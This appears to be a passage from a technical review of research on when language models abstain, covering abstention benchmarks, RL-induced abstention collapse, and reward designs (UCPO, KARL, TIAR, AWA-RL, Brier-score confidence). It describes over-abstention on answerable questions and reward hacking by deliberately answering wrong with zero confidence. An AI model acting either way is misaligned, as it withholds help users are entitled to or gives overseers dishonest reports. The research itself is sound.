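Refusing on safety grounds is different from admitting ignorance, which most released models seem to do too rarely. In tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, leading models of 2025 rarely abstained despite stated penalties, though abstention rates differed greatly between three benchmarks.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, none of the 11 models chose "I don't know" in any of about 70,000 responses, across 1,273 questions and five versions of the prompt. The models got between 6 and 36 percent of the questions wrong.

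On GPQA, which has much harder science questions, several models did abstain more often when errors were penalized. GPT-4o abstained on 5 percent of the questions with no penalty in the prompt and on 21 percent when an error would lose 100 points. DeepSeek-Chat's rate rose from 1.6 to 11 percent. Even these rates were far too low, because with a 100-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being correct is above 99 percent, and the models' accuracy without a penalty ranged from 24 to 74 percent. Mohamadi and colleagues infer that models express uncertainty when a question is hard, rather than when a mistake would be serious.

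A low abstention rate isn't always a fault. On GSM8K, the models got 85 to 96 percent of the problems right, so with a penalty of one point, answering nearly everything was close to the best policy. It became a mistake only at the higher penalties.

Some of the written reasoning suggests that the models could detect a doubtful question but didn't act on it. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning described a problem about two salaries as ambiguous and called "I don't know" the safest reply when an error would lose five points. The model then gave a wrong number.

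### Unanswerable questions

Models can also fail to abstain on questions that have no answer or leave out information needed to find one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions, alongside answerable ones. A response counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed doubt or pointed out what was wrong with the question.

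Recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on medical cases with missing information. Model size made almost no difference to average recall, which was similar for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning made recall worse. Abstention was 24 percent lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. They also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a checkpoint from each stage of training. Training the models to imitate good responses, and then on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, mostly improved recall, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered it again. Giving a reasoning model more tokens to think with raised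 its accuracy, but its recall stayed the same or fell.

As in the salary problem, the model often expressed doubt in its reasoning before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

Precision is more useful than recall for detecting the exploit, because it falls when a model abstains on questions it should answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high, so they focused on recall. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. Excessive abstention was therefore not the main problem in these models, all from early 2025 or before. But the benchmark assumes the model should answer every answerable question, even those it would get wrong, so it can't show whether the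 model's chance of being right justified a particular abstention.

### How training removes refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, give more direct evidence by comparing the same models before and after reinforcement learning. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training, all four models refused far fewer unanswerable questions. On a set of defective word problems, for example, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30 to 8 percent.

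Shi and colleagues then repeated the training after replacing 10 percent of the problems with unanswerable versions. On these, "I don't know" earned 1 and any other answer earned 0. On solvable problems, "I don't know" still earned nothing. The table compares training on solvable problems alone with training on the mixture:

| Model | Refused defective word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Right on GSM8K |
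|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

The mixture restored refusals in three of the four models without a collapse, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most 5 points. This is expected, because a model that refused everything would earn no reward on nine problems in ten. Accuracy fell more on a set of 40 competition problems, by 3 to 10 points.

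Accuracy on solvable problems fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. When half were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55 to 45 percent, and Llama's from 36 to 25 percent. The models may have refused problems they could solve, or they may have learned less mathematics because the unanswerable problems replaced half of the solvable ones.

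The results on factual questions are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues see them as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but all five of their tests with answerable questions were in mathematics. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would also score close to 99 percent on a set of only unanswerable ones. Testing the same models on answerable factual questions would show whether they had learned to tell the difference.

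### Models that know less and abstain more

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the leaderboard mentioned earlier, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. At its launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the highest accuracy, 39 percent each. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64 percent and GPT-5's was 81 percent. This rate appears to be the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If so, Grok 4 abstained on about 22 percent of all questions and GPT-5 on about 12 percent, so Grok 4 lost about ten fewer points per hundred questions at the same accuracy.

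The paper places Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B in a group with lower accuracy and low hallucination rates. It suggests that such models suit systems that can pass a question to a search tool when the model doesn't know the answer.

A model that had learned to abstain too much would also fall into this group. Its accuracy would be low because it declined questions it could answer, and it would hallucinate little because it answered so few. Leaderboard scores alone don't distinguish such a model from one that can answer fewer questions and abstains on the rest. The published scores give no evidence that either of the two named models abstains on questions it could answer, but only a forced-answer test could establish whether either does.

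### Why a collapse might never become public

None of the commercial models in these tests abstained on everything. The tests cover only a few dozen models, nearly all from 2025 or earlier, so they can't rule out such a collapse in other models. The openly released model that came closest is probably Ren and colleagues' research model, which declined 93 percent of SimpleQA questions, though most of those abstentions were probably justified.

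Released models are poor evidence of how often training goes wrong. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would fail basic tests before release, and its developer would return to an earlier checkpoint or change the reward. Companies have little reason to publish failed runs, which could reveal details of their training. Even in published research, choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score can hide a later collapse.

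Academic papers may have the opposite bias. Zeng et al. and Gao et al. reported collapses under a fixed reward while presenting methods meant to prevent them, so a baseline that failed badly made their own results look better. Their experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how common it is in commercial training.

Partial over-abstention is more likely to reach users than complete abstention. A model that declined a third of the medical questions it could answer might still pass its evaluations, and its wrong-answer rate would probably be low. Users would have no easy way to tell that it could have answered.

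## Remedies that adjust the reward during training

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether or not the model could have answered the question. Several groups have tried rewards that depend on how often the model gets the question right, aiming to reward abstention only on questions the model can't solve.

### UCPO: separate scales for answers and abstentions

In ordinary GRPO, answers and abstentions share one mean and one standard deviation, so a change in the number of abstentions changes the advantage of every answer. Zeng and colleagues separate the two in their method, UCPO. It processes each group of outputs in three steps:

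1. Discard the group if it has no right answer or no wrong answer.
2. Compute the advantages of the answers from the answers alone.
3. Give each abstention the advantage of a right answer multiplied by a gain, γ.

With P_r, P_w and P_u again standing for the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the gain is

γ = [P_w/(P_u + P_w)]·(1 − P_u) − w·[P_r/(P_r + P_w)]·P_u

The constant w is normally 1. The first term favours abstaining when wrong answers are common and abstentions are rare. The second discourages abstaining when abstentions are common and the remaining answers are accurate.

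In the earlier group of eight, with 1 right answer, 2 abstentions and 5 wrong answers, one of the six answers is right, so a right answer has an advantage of +2.24 and a wrong one −0.45. The gain is 0.714 × 0.75 − 0.167 × 0.25 = 0.49, and each abstention gets an advantage of 0.49 × 2.24 = +1.10. If the group instead has 1 right answer, 5 abstentions and 2 wrong answers, the gain falls to −0.10 and each abstention's advantage to −0.14. A fixed reward of 0.5 would still give those abstentions an advantage of +0.21.

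The advantages of the answers add up to zero on their own, so the sign of γ alone decides whether a group makes abstaining more or less likely. For a given accuracy, Zeng and colleagues prove that γ is positive below one particular share of abstentions and negative above it. Solving their formula for that share gives:

| Accuracy of the answers | Share of abstentions at which γ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 62% |
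| 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 22% |

(They write that γ is zero when the three kinds of output are equally common. Their formula gives 1/6.)

This target differs from the break-even rule, under which the model either always answers a given question or never does, depending on its chance of being right. With large groups and separate parameters for each question, UCPO would train a model to decline about one time in five on a question it answers with 90 percent accuracy. That could be sensible if the model declines when its reasoning has gone wrong, but the gain does not measure whether it does.

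Groups of eight are too small for γ to reach its full range of −1 to 1. Among the groups that UCPO keeps, γ runs only from −0.35 to 0.73. In the experiments, Zeng and colleagues therefore averaged each group's gain with the mean gain of the batch and stretched the result with tanh(2γ).

### What UCPO gains and loses

Removing one component at a time shows how much each contributes. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the test sets in each domain:

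| Version of UCPO | Abstained, mathematics | F1, mathematics | Abstained, general tasks | F1, general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 39% | 22.65 | 47% | 43.10 |
| Without the gain adjustment | 80% | 13.16 | 80% | 23.41 |
| Without separate normalization | 50% | 16.21 | 12% | 48.63 |
| Without the filter | 38% | 22.93 | 43% | 43.05 |

The gain adjustment does the most to prevent heavy abstention. With separate normalization alone, the model still abstains on four out of five outputs. Measuring only accuracy on answered questions would have missed this, because on mathematics that accuracy was higher without the gain adjustment (35 percent) than with it (28 percent).

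The filter made almost no difference to the final scores, though Zeng and colleagues report that without it, the mathematics runs collapsed late in training. The scores for the unfiltered version presumably come from a checkpoint before the collapse.

On mathematics, the complete method did better than every fixed reward tested. The best fixed reward had an F1 of 13.31, below the 20.05 of plain GRPO with a binary reward. On MATH500, the published scores imply that the model answered about 45 percent of all problems correctly both before and after UCPO training, while its wrong answers fell from 54 to 29 percent.

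UCPO did less well on the general tasks, where Llama's F1 was 43.10, compared with 49.25 under plain GRPO. Llama also scored slightly higher with two of the three fixed rewards than with UCPO, and with the third, 0.2, it scored 50.96 but never abstained. The 43.10 comes from the worst of three UCPO training runs, but their average, 44.29, is still well below plain GRPO's score.

Zeng and colleagues reply that these are multiple-choice tests, where a model can be right by luck, and that UCPO turns lucky guesses into abstentions. The scores support this for GPQA. Per hundred questions, the UCPO model gave about 16 fewer right answers than the GRPO model and 53 fewer wrong ones. So about 23 percent of the answers it no longer gave were right, close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options. F1 is also a poor measure here because it rewards blind guessing. At the GRPO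 model's score, F1 rises with any answer that has more than a 14 percent chance of being right, and a blind guess has a 25 percent chance.

Luck explains less of the loss in right answers on MMLU-Redux2. The UCPO model gave 11 fewer right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones, so 43 percent of the answers it gave up were right. The model probably had some knowledge of those questions. Abstaining on them was still reasonable if a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, but a user who would accept a good guess is worse off.

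With UCPO, the developer still has to choose how cautious the model should be, by setting w. Increasing w from 1 to 2 raised F1 on the general tasks from 43.1 to 45.1, but accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 58.6 to 54.5 percent.

### KARL: abstention pays only when every answer is wrong

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, uses a simpler signal. It checks whether any of the eight outputs for a question is right:

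| Output | At least one right answer in the group | No right answer in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | (none) |
| Abstention | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 |

Because the check uses the outputs of the current policy, a question can move from one column to the other as the model learns.

Training has two stages of equal length. In the first, half of the questions use this table and the rest use a binary reward. The binary reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, so a group containing only these has no effect on training. Mixing the two rewards weakens the early push toward abstention while keeping some abstentions in the samples. In the second stage, every question uses the table.

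On NaturalQuestions, KARL gave Llama more right answers than the fixed reward but also more wrong ones. The last column counts a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1, per hundred questions:

| Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 |
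| KARL's reward table throughout | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% | +22.0 |
| First stage throughout | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% | +19.2 |

Before training, the model got 38.7 percent right, so KARL cut its errors by more than two thirds without losing right answers.

KARL's reward table did no better than the fixed reward when used alone (third row). The improvement came from combining it with a first stage in which the model learned to answer more questions.

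KARL answered 13 more questions per hundred than the fixed-reward model, getting 7.8 more right and 5.2 more wrong, so it scores higher only if an error loses less than 1.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the limit is about 0.75 points. With that model, KARL got 26.3 percent right and 24.2 percent wrong. If an error loses one point, that is a score of +2.1, compared with +6.8 for the fixed-reward model. Gao and colleagues count both results as successes because they judge the models by Rely, the score that can reward abstaining at random.

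### Whether one lucky success revives guessing

If any answer in a group is right, every abstention in that group is treated the same as an error. On a question the model answers correctly 30 percent of the time, a group of six answers contains at least one right answer 88 percent of the time. In those groups, the update discourages abstaining, even though the model would usually be wrong if it answered.

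The effect on the threshold can be worked out as before, by averaging an abstention's advantage over the possible numbers of right answers:

| Answers in a group of eight | Chance of being right above which training favours answering |
|---|---|
| 6 | about 0.22 |
| 2 | about 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

KARL encourages guessing when most outputs are answers. It then trains the model to attempt questions it gets right only one time in four, whereas the fixed reward of the same scale sets the threshold at one in two. This effect weakens as abstentions become more common, which should produce a mixture of answers and abstentions on such questions.

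Larger groups are more likely to include a lucky success, so they should lead to more guessing. Increasing the group size from 4 to 8 did lower abstention from 57 to 41 percent and raise wrong answers from 12 to 17 percent. A further increase to 16 changed almost nothing, so this explanation is incomplete. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the result at 4 to the check, which often misses that the model can solve a question when there are so few samples.

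Training on easy questions, which the original model got right about 90 percent of the time, brought guessing back in full. Nearly every group contained a right answer, so abstaining was almost never worthwhile. On the ordinary test questions, the trained model abstained only 0.5 percent of the time and got 51 percent wrong. A fixed reward might fail in the same way, since abstaining isn't worthwhile at 90 percent accuracy under that reward either. Training on hard questions, with about 10 percent initial accuracy, worked as well as the standard mix.

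On the standard mix, the model trained with KARL's reward table throughout got 14.0 percent of questions wrong, slightly more than the 11.5 percent under the fixed reward and far below the 55.3 percent before training. A developer who wants a high break-even probability would still need a different rule, such as penalizing abstention only if most of the group's answers are right.

### TIAR: the same threshold with a stronger push

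Pan and colleagues start from rewards of +1, 0 and −1 for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. They argue that the reward for abstaining should equal the loss it avoids minus the gain it gives up. If p is the chance of being right, that is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

An abstention then earns +1 on a hopeless question and −1 on one the model always solves. This looks like a threshold that adapts to difficulty, but the break-even probability stays where it was. Answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it pays more than abstaining when

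2p − 1 > 1 − 2p

which simplifies to 4p > 2, or p > ½. With the fixed reward of 0 the condition is 2p − 1 > 0, which also gives p > ½. The new reward only doubles the difference between the two choices, from 2p − 1 to 4p − 2. A comparison with the fixed reward already takes account of the avoided loss and the lost gain, because both are part of what answering earns. The new reward counts them a second time.

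In GRPO, putting 1 − 2p into the reward table raises the group's mean reward on a hard question, which lowers the advantage of the rare right answers. When Pan and colleagues tried this, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points, while abstention F1 rose by 0.15. Their method, TIAR, therefore computes the ordinary advantages and then adds 1 − 2p to those of the abstentions, estimating p from the answers in the group.

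In the group with 1 right answer, 2 abstentions and 5 wrong answers, this estimate is 1/6. Each abstention's advantage rises from +0.71 under the fixed reward to +1.37. The two abstentions' combined advantage rises from +1.41 to +2.75, which exceeds the right answer's +2.12. On hard questions, TIAR therefore strengthens the imbalance that Zeng and colleagues blame for the collapse. On easy questions, it lowers the advantage of abstaining, for example from −0.90 to −1.61 in a group with 6 right answers, 1 wrong answer and 1 abstention.

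The tests don't show a clear benefit of TIAR over the fixed reward. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 questions from CRAG, and evaluated them on AbstentionBench. With Llama, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If each comparison were a coin toss, TIAR would score higher on at least 17 about 36 percent of the time. It had higher accuracy on 11 of the 24 datasets that measure accuracy, and average accuracy was practically unchanged, at 72.6 percent against 72.7.

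The paper reports that TIAR has the best average abstention F1, 71.9, but elsewhere it gives 72.45 for the fixed reward. The two averages may cover different data. The paper also reports that TIAR scores best in five of six categories, but this count includes ties and categories where TIAR wins with either model. TIAR leads or ties on two of the example datasets for which the paper prints Llama results.

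Each result comes from one training run, and the variation between runs may be larger than the effect. Pan and colleagues varied the weight of the added term and measured accuracy on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. Accuracy was 54 percent without the term, 37 percent at a weight of 0.3, 56 percent at 0.5 and 55 percent at 1. There is no obvious reason why a weight of 0.3 should lower accuracy so much when larger weights do not.

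The experiment also can't show whether TIAR prevents an all-abstain collapse, because the fixed-reward model didn't collapse either. Che and colleagues suggest two reasons why such runs succeed. When answers are rare, dividing by the standard deviation replaces every penalty with 1, so it doesn't distort a penalty of λ = 1. The training data, which researchers chose or supplied with web pages, may also keep average accuracy above the break-even probability.

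### Generous first, then cut

Bottman and Oblomkov leave the reward table fixed within each phase and change it once. Their ratio pr/b compares the expected reward for an honest attempt with the guaranteed payment, and a run is safe when it is above 1. A model that is too weak for the intended rewards can train in two steps:

1. Train with a larger reward for successful attempts, so that the ratio is above 1 and the model's success rate rises.
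2. Measure the new success rate. Once the ratio would be above 1 under the intended rewards, switch to them.

They tested this on the Datalog logic problems, where a claim without proof earns the guaranteed reward. On the easier version, training a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0 raised its success rate from 0.77 to 0.87. They then cut the reward for solving a problem, so that the ratio was 1.06 for the improved model but would have been 0.95 for the original. Over the next 100 steps, between 89 and 99 percent of the improved model's verdicts on the relevant problems were honest. For models trained with the lower reward from the start, that share fell to between 6 and 48 percent before recovering.

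On the harder version, the first phase rewarded only valid proofs and raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. In three runs after the cut, the model stayed at least 67 percent honest for 160 steps. Without the first phase, honesty fell to between 4 and 15 percent and had recovered to at most 47 percent by the end. All three successful runs started from the same improved model, so they don't test whether the first phase is reliable.

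The criterion may be stricter than necessary. When rewards were random in the first phase, on the easier version, the success rate didn't rise and the ratio after the cut was only 0.93. Honesty still ended at 83 percent, after dipping to 29 percent.

Nobody has tested the schedule on abstention. The equivalent in an abstention-reward run would be to start with a small r_u and raise it to its intended value once the model's accuracy exceeds that value. For a model that is right 40 percent of the time, r_u might start at 0.2 and rise to 0.5 when accuracy passes 50 percent.

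Two differences between Datalog and abstention training make the result hard to predict. First, the claim that earns the guaranteed reward in Datalog is also the correct verdict on half of the problems, so the model never stops producing it. Abstentions, by contrast, can disappear during a generous phase, leaving a later increase in r_u with nothing to reinforce, as happened to Gao and colleagues after a purely binary first stage. Second, part of the early fall in honesty on Datalog comes from training on the problems where that claim is correct. A first phase removes this pressure even if the model gains no skill. Abstention training has no such problems, so all of the protection would have to come from higher accuracy.

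The schedule also looks only at average accuracy. It could keep a model answering without teaching it which questions to decline.

### Search agents

A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search tool, reads the results and repeats this until it answers. Abstaining saves it many steps, and a failed search gives it a good reason to stop. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with groups of 16 and no KL anchor.

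The effect of a fixed abstention reward depended on whether the agent had first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. Without this preparation, a reward of only 0.05 led the agent to abstain on 99.9 percent of test questions and get none right. When abstaining earned nothing, the same model learned to answer 49 percent of the questions correctly. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 5 percent.

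Even a reward this small can cause a collapse in GRPO, because its size cancels out in any group without a right answer, and an untrained search agent probably produces many such groups. The collapse happened even though Zhang and colleagues had removed the questions that the model always failed in preliminary attempts.

Their remedy, AWA-RL, sets a separate reward for each question:

1. Train a model without an abstention reward and measure its success rate p on every training question, counting anything below 0.05 as 0.05.
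2. Raise p to a power c between 0 and 1, which they call the courage factor. The basic reward for abstaining is 1 − p^c.
3. During training, compare the share of abstentions in each batch with the share expected from step 2. If it is too high, lower the reward towards −1; if it is too low, raise it towards 1.

With c = 0.2, the basic reward for abstaining is 0.28 on a question with a 20 percent success rate and 0.04 on one with an 80 percent rate. If the agent should abstain on 30 percent of a batch but abstains on 65 percent, it is halfway between the expected share and total abstention. The reward then moves halfway to −1, so 0.28 becomes −0.36. Averaging over recent batches and rounding keep the reward from changing at every step.

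Zhang and colleagues place the break-even point where p^c equals 1 − p^c. But an attempt earns p on average, not p^c, so before the batch adjustment the break-even probability solves p = 1 − p^c. At c = 0.2 it is about 0.25, while their condition gives 0.03. At c = 1 both give 0.5.

The results, averaged over three test sets, were:

| Preparation | Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
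|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| None | fixed, 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| None | AWA-RL, c = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Imitation | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Imitation | fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Imitation | fixed, 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% |
| Imitation | AWA-RL, c = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Imitation | AWA-RL, c = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

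AWA-RL clearly helped the unprepared agent, which answered three quarters of the questions instead of almost none. For the prepared agent, the benefit depends on the setting. At c = 0.2, it got 4 more questions per hundred right than with a fixed reward of 0.2, with nearly the same number of errors. At c = 1, it got 2 more right but also 2 more wrong than with a fixed reward of 0.6, so the balance between correct answers and errors changed without improving.

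Preparation by imitation prevented the collapse at every fixed reward tested, from 0.2 to 0.8. This is the study's clearest sign that the agent's initial ability matters more than the exact reward. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had less predictable effects. When these questions made up 30 percent of the data, the unprepared agent abstained on 52 percent of test questions and the prepared one on 2 percent.

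The method requires an extra training run and an extra pass over the data to measure p. Those estimates then stay fixed while the agent improves, and the batch adjustment corrects only the average. The courage factor also needs to be chosen carefully, because at c = 1 the unprepared agent was less accurate when it answered (47.5 percent) than the agent with no abstention reward (50.0 percent). Zhang and colleagues add that an agent trained this way might decline more questions about minority cultures and other subjects it knows poorly.

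### Which groups to discard

UCPO's filter seems to conflict with the proof by Che and colleagues that discarding groups with identical rewards can't repair a collapse. The two filters remove different groups. For any filter,

average update = (share kept × average update from kept groups) + (share discarded × average update from discarded groups)

The proof covers groups with identical rewards, for which the second term is zero. UCPO discards those groups too, but also groups that mix abstentions with answers that are all wrong or all right. These mixed groups carry a signal, so removing them changes the average.

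Suppose a group has two abstentions and six answers, each answer has a 20 percent chance of being right, and the reward for abstaining is fixed at 0.5. The average advantage of an abstention is then +0.80. Groups without a right answer make up 26 percent of all groups but contribute 0.45 of that average. Discarding them leaves 0.35, averaged over all sampled groups, including the discarded ones. The filter would remove more than half of the push toward abstention but would not reverse it. Che and colleagues conclude that a repair has to change either the score or the way training computes advantages. UCPO changes how training computes advantages.

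The methods handle groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions in opposite ways:

| Method | Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions |
|---|---|
| DAPO | kept |
| UCPO | discarded |
| KARL, first stage | no effect for half of the questions; abstention rewarded for the rest |
| KARL, second stage | abstention rewarded |
| TIAR | abstention rewarded more than under the fixed reward |
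| AWA-RL | kept, after removing questions the model always failed beforehand |

A drawback of UCPO's choice is that questions the model can never answer correctly contribute nothing to training, although abstaining is most justified on them. The model has to learn to abstain by training on questions it sometimes gets right, then apply the habit to the rest. It does this fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions in AbstentionBench, a Llama model trained with UCPO abstained on an average of 61 percent of the unanswerable ones, compared with 40 percent when trained with a fixed reward of 0.5, with about the same precision.

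KARL's first stage is a compromise because it removes the early push for only half of the questions. No study has compared these choices with the rest of the training held constant.

All four methods work only before the collapse into abstention is complete. Once every output in a group abstains, UCPO discards the group, TIAR leaves its advantages at zero, and KARL and AWA-RL give all of its outputs the same reward, so even AWA-RL's strongest penalty, −1 for every abstention, has no effect. UCPO's negative gain also applies to fewer groups as answers become rare, because it needs a right and a wrong answer in the same group. If a model answers 5 percent of the time and is right half the time, only about 3 percent of groups of eight contain both.

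## Training a confidence report instead of an abstain option

All four of those methods keep the option to abstain and change the reward for it. Che and colleagues would remove the option during training. Their model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, its estimated chance of being right. The system abstains only once the model is in use, by withholding any answer whose reported confidence is below the break-even probability.

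With this design, the developer doesn't have to choose an error penalty before training. The same model could help with homework at a threshold of 0.5 and with diagnoses at 0.99. The threshold only works if the reported confidence is accurate, though, so training has to reward accurate reports.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier published a suitable score for probability forecasts in 1950. In the form that Che and colleagues use, it is

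1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score is

p·[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)·[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The report c appears only in the last term, which disappears when c equals p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. For a question with p = 0.3, different reports earn on average:

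| Reported confidence | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.70 |

The slope of the expected score with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(p − c). At c = 0 the slope is 2p, or 0.6 in this example, so the score still pushes c upwards. With an abstain option, the slope is multiplied by σ'(v), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. Training a confidence report avoids this factor because every output contains an answer and every grade provides information.

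Training on a hard question also lowers a confidence report only until it reaches p, whereas it keeps pushing a model with an abstain option towards silence for as long as the model answers at all. In the earlier example, the model has a 90 percent chance on half the questions and a 20 percent chance on the rest. If it can't tell the two kinds apart from its internal signals, the report settles at 0.55 for both. At λ = 4.5, the deployed system would then withhold every answer, just like a collapsed model. But the model keeps answering during training, so it can still learn to separate the two kinds.

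Che and colleagues prove that, when the confidence signal is fixed, the report converges to the best available fit from any starting point. In their simulation, the report's parameters came within 0.001 of the best ones by about time 11, long before the model with an abstain option began to recover.

They also compared the two designs at time 10,000 with λ = 4.5, using greedy decoding and confidence signals of three qualities:

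| Confidence signal | Best possible coverage | Coverage with an abstain option | Coverage with a confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

Part of this gap comes from the difference in anchors. The abstaining policy had the usual KL anchor, while the confidence report had a penalty on how far its parameters moved. When Che and colleagues gave the abstaining policy the parameter penalty, its coverage reached 23.4 percent with the medium signal and 46.8 percent with the strong one. It still answered nothing with the weak signal.

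A confidence report can also lose its gradient. In one simulation, Che and colleagues gave every report below a threshold of 0.75 the same score. The learned confidence then drifted to 0.7499 and stayed there, and the system never did better than with the full score. A similar problem could arise if the model writes its confidence as an ordinary token, because the training update for a token shrinks with the token's probability. A model that almost always wrote "0" would hardly learn to write anything else. Che and colleagues consider this harmless in practice because language models start out overconfident.

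### A wrong answer with zero confidence

The Brier score also offers a guaranteed reward. A model that deliberately answers wrong and reports zero confidence always scores 1 − (0 − 0)² = 1. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, an honest attempt reported with confidence p scores 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.79 when p = 0.3. This average is below 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so failing on purpose scores higher even on a question the model gets right 99 percent of the time.

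On hard questions, the score also discourages gradual improvement. If a model raises its chance of answering correctly from 0.2 to 0.3 and reports it honestly, its expected score falls from 0.84 to 0.79.

The obvious repair is to add a reward α for a right answer. The honest total becomes

αp + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + (α − 1)p + p²

while the deliberate failure still earns 1. With α = 1 and p = 0.3, the honest attempt earns 1.09 and is the better choice. In general it earns more when

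p > 1 − α

A weight below 1 therefore recreates the abstention reward. At α = 0.5, a wrong answer with zero confidence works like an abstention with a break-even probability of 0.5.

Che and colleagues require α to be greater than 1, for a reason that concerns the slope. For a given report c, the expected total is αp + 1 − p + 2pc − c², and its slope with respect to p is

α − 1 + 2c

At zero confidence, expected reward changes with accuracy at a rate of α − 1. If α is below 1, a model that reports zero confidence gets a higher expected reward by becoming less accurate. If α is above 1, higher accuracy increases the expected reward at every level of confidence.

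When α = 1, the slope of the expected reward is zero for a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence. The model can increase its reward by raising its accuracy and confidence together, but the incentive is very weak at first. On a question with a 1 percent chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.0001 more than a deliberate failure when α = 1, and 0.0101 more when α = 2.

### Confidence as a bet at every threshold

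Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which reward rules are safe in general. They considered rules that give a reward of f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's reported confidence and f and g are any smooth functions. They call it "confidence reward hacking" when a model answers wrongly on purpose so that its low confidence is accurate.

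A model can always make itself less accurate. If it has a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly, it can lower this to 30 percent by writing gibberish half the time, and report 0.3. A scoring rule is therefore safe only if the expected reward for honest reporting never falls as p, the chance of being right, rises. For a proper scoring rule that gives f(p) for a right answer and g(p) for a wrong one, the slope of that expected reward is f(p) − g(p), which is smallest when p is near zero. It is therefore enough to check that, when the reported confidence is near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

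The plain Brier score fails the test because, at zero confidence, a right answer earns 0 and a wrong one earns 1. If right answers earn an extra α, a right answer at zero confidence earns α while a wrong one still earns 1, so α must be at least 1. Tan and colleagues allow α = 1 because their definition covers only cases where the chance of being right is strictly above zero, and there the reward for reporting confidence honestly rises with accuracy.

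They also prove that every safe rule is an average, over many thresholds t, of the test that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a mistake has a penalty of t/(1 − t). The rule may also add a fixed bonus for right answers. A report of 0.7 counts as answering in every test with a threshold below 0.7 and abstaining in the others. With equal weight on all thresholds, a report of c gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Weights that decline steadily as t rises give the Brier score with α = 1.

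Tan and colleagues take the averaging idea from two earlier papers, one of them *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The two designs in this section are related because, as the weight concentrates on a single threshold, the rule turns back into the ordinary error penalty, and any report below that threshold is an abstention.

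### Models that learned to be wrong

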